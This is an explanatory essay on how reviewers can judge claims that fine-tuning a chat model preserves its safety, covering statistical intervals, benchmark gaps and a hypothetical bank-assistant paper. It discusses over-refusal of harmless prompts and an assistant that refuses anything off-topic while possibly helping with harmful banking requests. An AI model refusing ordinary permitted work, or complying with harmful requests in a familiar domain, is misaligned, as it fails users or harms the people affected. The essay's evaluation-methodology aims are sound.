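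Three failures in 159 give a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.6% to 5.4%, so a rate reported to four decimal places looks much more precise than it is. A reviewer should ask for the prompt lists and the number of runs. They should also ask which prompts the team used to locate the refusal-related activity, because using test prompts for that step would be leakage.

The paper's safety tests include no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Heimann and Jacob's experiment, ordinary fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 19.8% to 7.3%. A method that preserves a model's refusals may also preserve the unnecessary ones, so over-refusal is an obvious thing to measure.

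### What the written standards require

Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to consistently reject papers that ignore good practice, and they want conference organisers to put the requirements in writing. NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, already have some such guidelines. The team thinks each subfield needs its own guidelines, because researchers are less likely to take a general rule seriously if it is unrealistic or irrelevant to their work.

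Besides full test sets and hand-checked grades, they ask authors to measure over-refusal alongside safety, report results from more than one judge, and sample answers at settings users would encounter. They also want a full record of how each model was run. In one of their experiments, the success rate of the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups with a system prompt, but was 47% without one. A developer who tested an original model with a system prompt and a fine-tuned model without one could mistake the effect of the change in settings for an effect of training.

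Yu and colleagues approach the problem from the side of people who build benchmarks. Their review of 210 safety benchmarks found that:

- 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks;
- 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out;
- 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates;
- 143 (68%) use only isolated, single-turn exchanges;
- 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels they use.

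One researcher classified the benchmarks and a second checked the results. The team recommends treating the exact counts as indications of a trend. Even so, a reviewer can't assume that a published benchmark comes with a clear statement of its limits, and may have to ask for one when reviewing a fine-tuning paper.

The review includes a checklist of 37 items, each marked with the effort it takes. Many of the easiest only require authors to state details such as which risks they excluded, where the prompts came from, or which model version and settings they used. Others require confidence intervals, checks for leaked data, or evidence that the prompts resemble real use.

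Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The benchmark fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and did not meet the other 15. It did well on explaining whose rules define a harm and on checking its judge against human judgments, but it gave refusal rates without confidence intervals. The checklist has no pass mark, and the items are not equally important to every claim. When a developer compares two versions of one model, a lack of community involvement matters little, but a missing confidence interval could undermine the comparison.

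The two sets of advice conflict in places. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to share standard prompt sets, limited to requests that most developers consider harmful, so that comparisons between models are fair. Yu and colleagues criticise 186 benchmarks for relying on fixed data. They want tests that search for unfamiliar risks and preserve disagreement about what counts as harm.

Two reviewers can give different advice about a prompt set and both be right, because their advice suits different claims. A comparison between an original and a fine-tuned model needs the same prompts for both. Disputed requests make a change in the refusal rate harder to interpret. A claim about safety in deployment needs evidence about harms that a standard set may omit, including harms that only some groups of users recognise.

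None of the 37 checklist items covers over-refusal, which Beyer and colleagues treat as essential. Neither paper sets a minimum number of prompts, requires a margin for a claim that nothing changed, or recommends repeating the fine-tuning or counting groups of near-duplicates instead of individual prompts. An author could follow all of the advice and still claim too much from a single training run, so reviewers have to raise these points themselves.

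### An invented submission about a bank assistant

Suppose a team fine-tunes an open chat model once on a bank's conversations with its customers. The team draws 100 prompts at random from AdvBench and finds that the resulting assistant complies with none of them. The paper concludes that "safety is preserved".

The word "preserved" implies a comparison with the original model, which the team did not test. If the original also refused all 100 prompts, the test shows no difference on requests that nearly every safety-trained model refuses. If the original helped with a few, fine-tuning may have increased refusals, and the reviewer would want to know why.

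A perfect score may have little to do with safety. A model trained on bank conversations may learn to answer any request outside banking with a sentence such as "I can only help with banking questions". It would then refuse requests about bombs or malware without judging whether they are harmful. It might still help with a harmful request about banking, because the subject is familiar. The reviewer can ask the team to read the 100 answers and report how many were refusals of this kind.

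AdvBench contains few prompts that would reveal such a problem. It has 19 prompts that mention insider trading, so a random sample of 100 would include about four. A bank's customers could also ask for help with laundering money, deceiving an elderly relative or opening an account in someone else's name. The team needs prompts on these subjects before it can say anything about the harms most relevant to its product.

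The reviewer next considers how much 100 refusals can show. If the prompts were independent, the model's compliance rate on similar blunt requests would be at most about 3%, at 95% confidence. But AdvBench has many near-duplicates. If the 100 prompts contained only 60 different requests, counting each request once would raise that limit to about 5%.

One training run is enough for a claim about this assistant, but not about the training recipe. By the same calculation, one successful run is compatible with a recipe that fails up to 95% of the time, and five successful runs would lower that limit only to 45%. Measuring the compliance rate in each run would provide more information than counting passes.

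The reviewer also needs to know whether the team tried several versions and chose this one by its AdvBench score, and whether the training data included any harmful requests paired with refusals. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers on its reviewer form to put important questions to authors and word them carefully. These two questions are important because a yes to either would make even the perfect score unreliable.

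With the current data, the team could write, "The fine-tuned assistant declined all 100 of the AdvBench requests we sampled, in single-turn English conversations." It could add the 5% limit for similar requests after grouping the near-duplicates. It should leave out comparisons with the original model and general statements about safety.

A stronger claim would not require much computing. The table lists further tests, starting with the cheapest.

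| Test | New answers | What a good result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Read the existing 100 answers | 0 | The refusals were responses to harm, not to an unfamiliar subject |
| Run the original model on the same 100 prompts | 100 | Both versions decline blunt requests |
| Run both models on 60 harmful and 60 harmless banking requests | 240 | The assistant declines harmful banking requests and still answers ordinary ones |
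| Run both models on XSTest's 250 safe prompts | 500 | Over-refusal has not risen by more than a set margin |
| Run both models on 430 SORRY-Bench prompts | 860 | Compliance has not risen by more than a set margin across many harms |
| Repeat the training four times and test each model on the 430 prompts and the 120 banking requests | 2,200 | The results hold for the recipe as well as for one model |

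The first five tests need 1,700 new answers, which a small model can produce quickly. The banking requests would probably take the most work, because someone who knows the field has to write them. The team should write them after choosing the final version of the assistant, and could pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request for help hiding the source of cash could be paired with a question about why banks report large deposits. If the assistant refused all 60 harmful requests, and they were different enough from one another, its compliance rate on requests like them would be below about 5%.

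The team should remove SORRY-Bench's ten prompts on financial advice before it sees any results, because a bank assistant may be meant to answer them. If fine-tuning has not changed the true compliance rate and the two models differ on no more than about 6% of the prompts, the other 430 would give the team an 80% chance of confirming that compliance has not risen by 3 percentage points or more. To cover the way customers write, the team could add the versions of the prompts Xie and colleagues made with slang, misspellings and questions in place of commands.

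If the assistant passes the first five tests, the team could claim that, on these prompts, fine-tuning did not raise compliance or over-refusal by more than the stated margins, and that the assistant declined the harmful banking requests. The team would still have no evidence about long conversations, other languages or determined attackers. It needs the last test only if it recommends its recipe to others.

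The reviewer's decision should depend on how much the paper relies on the safety claim. If the main contribution is a better banking assistant, the team can replace "safety is preserved" with the narrower sentence and lose very little. If it is a way of fine-tuning without losing safety, changing the sentence would remove the central result, and the reviewer should ask for the tests before accepting the paper.
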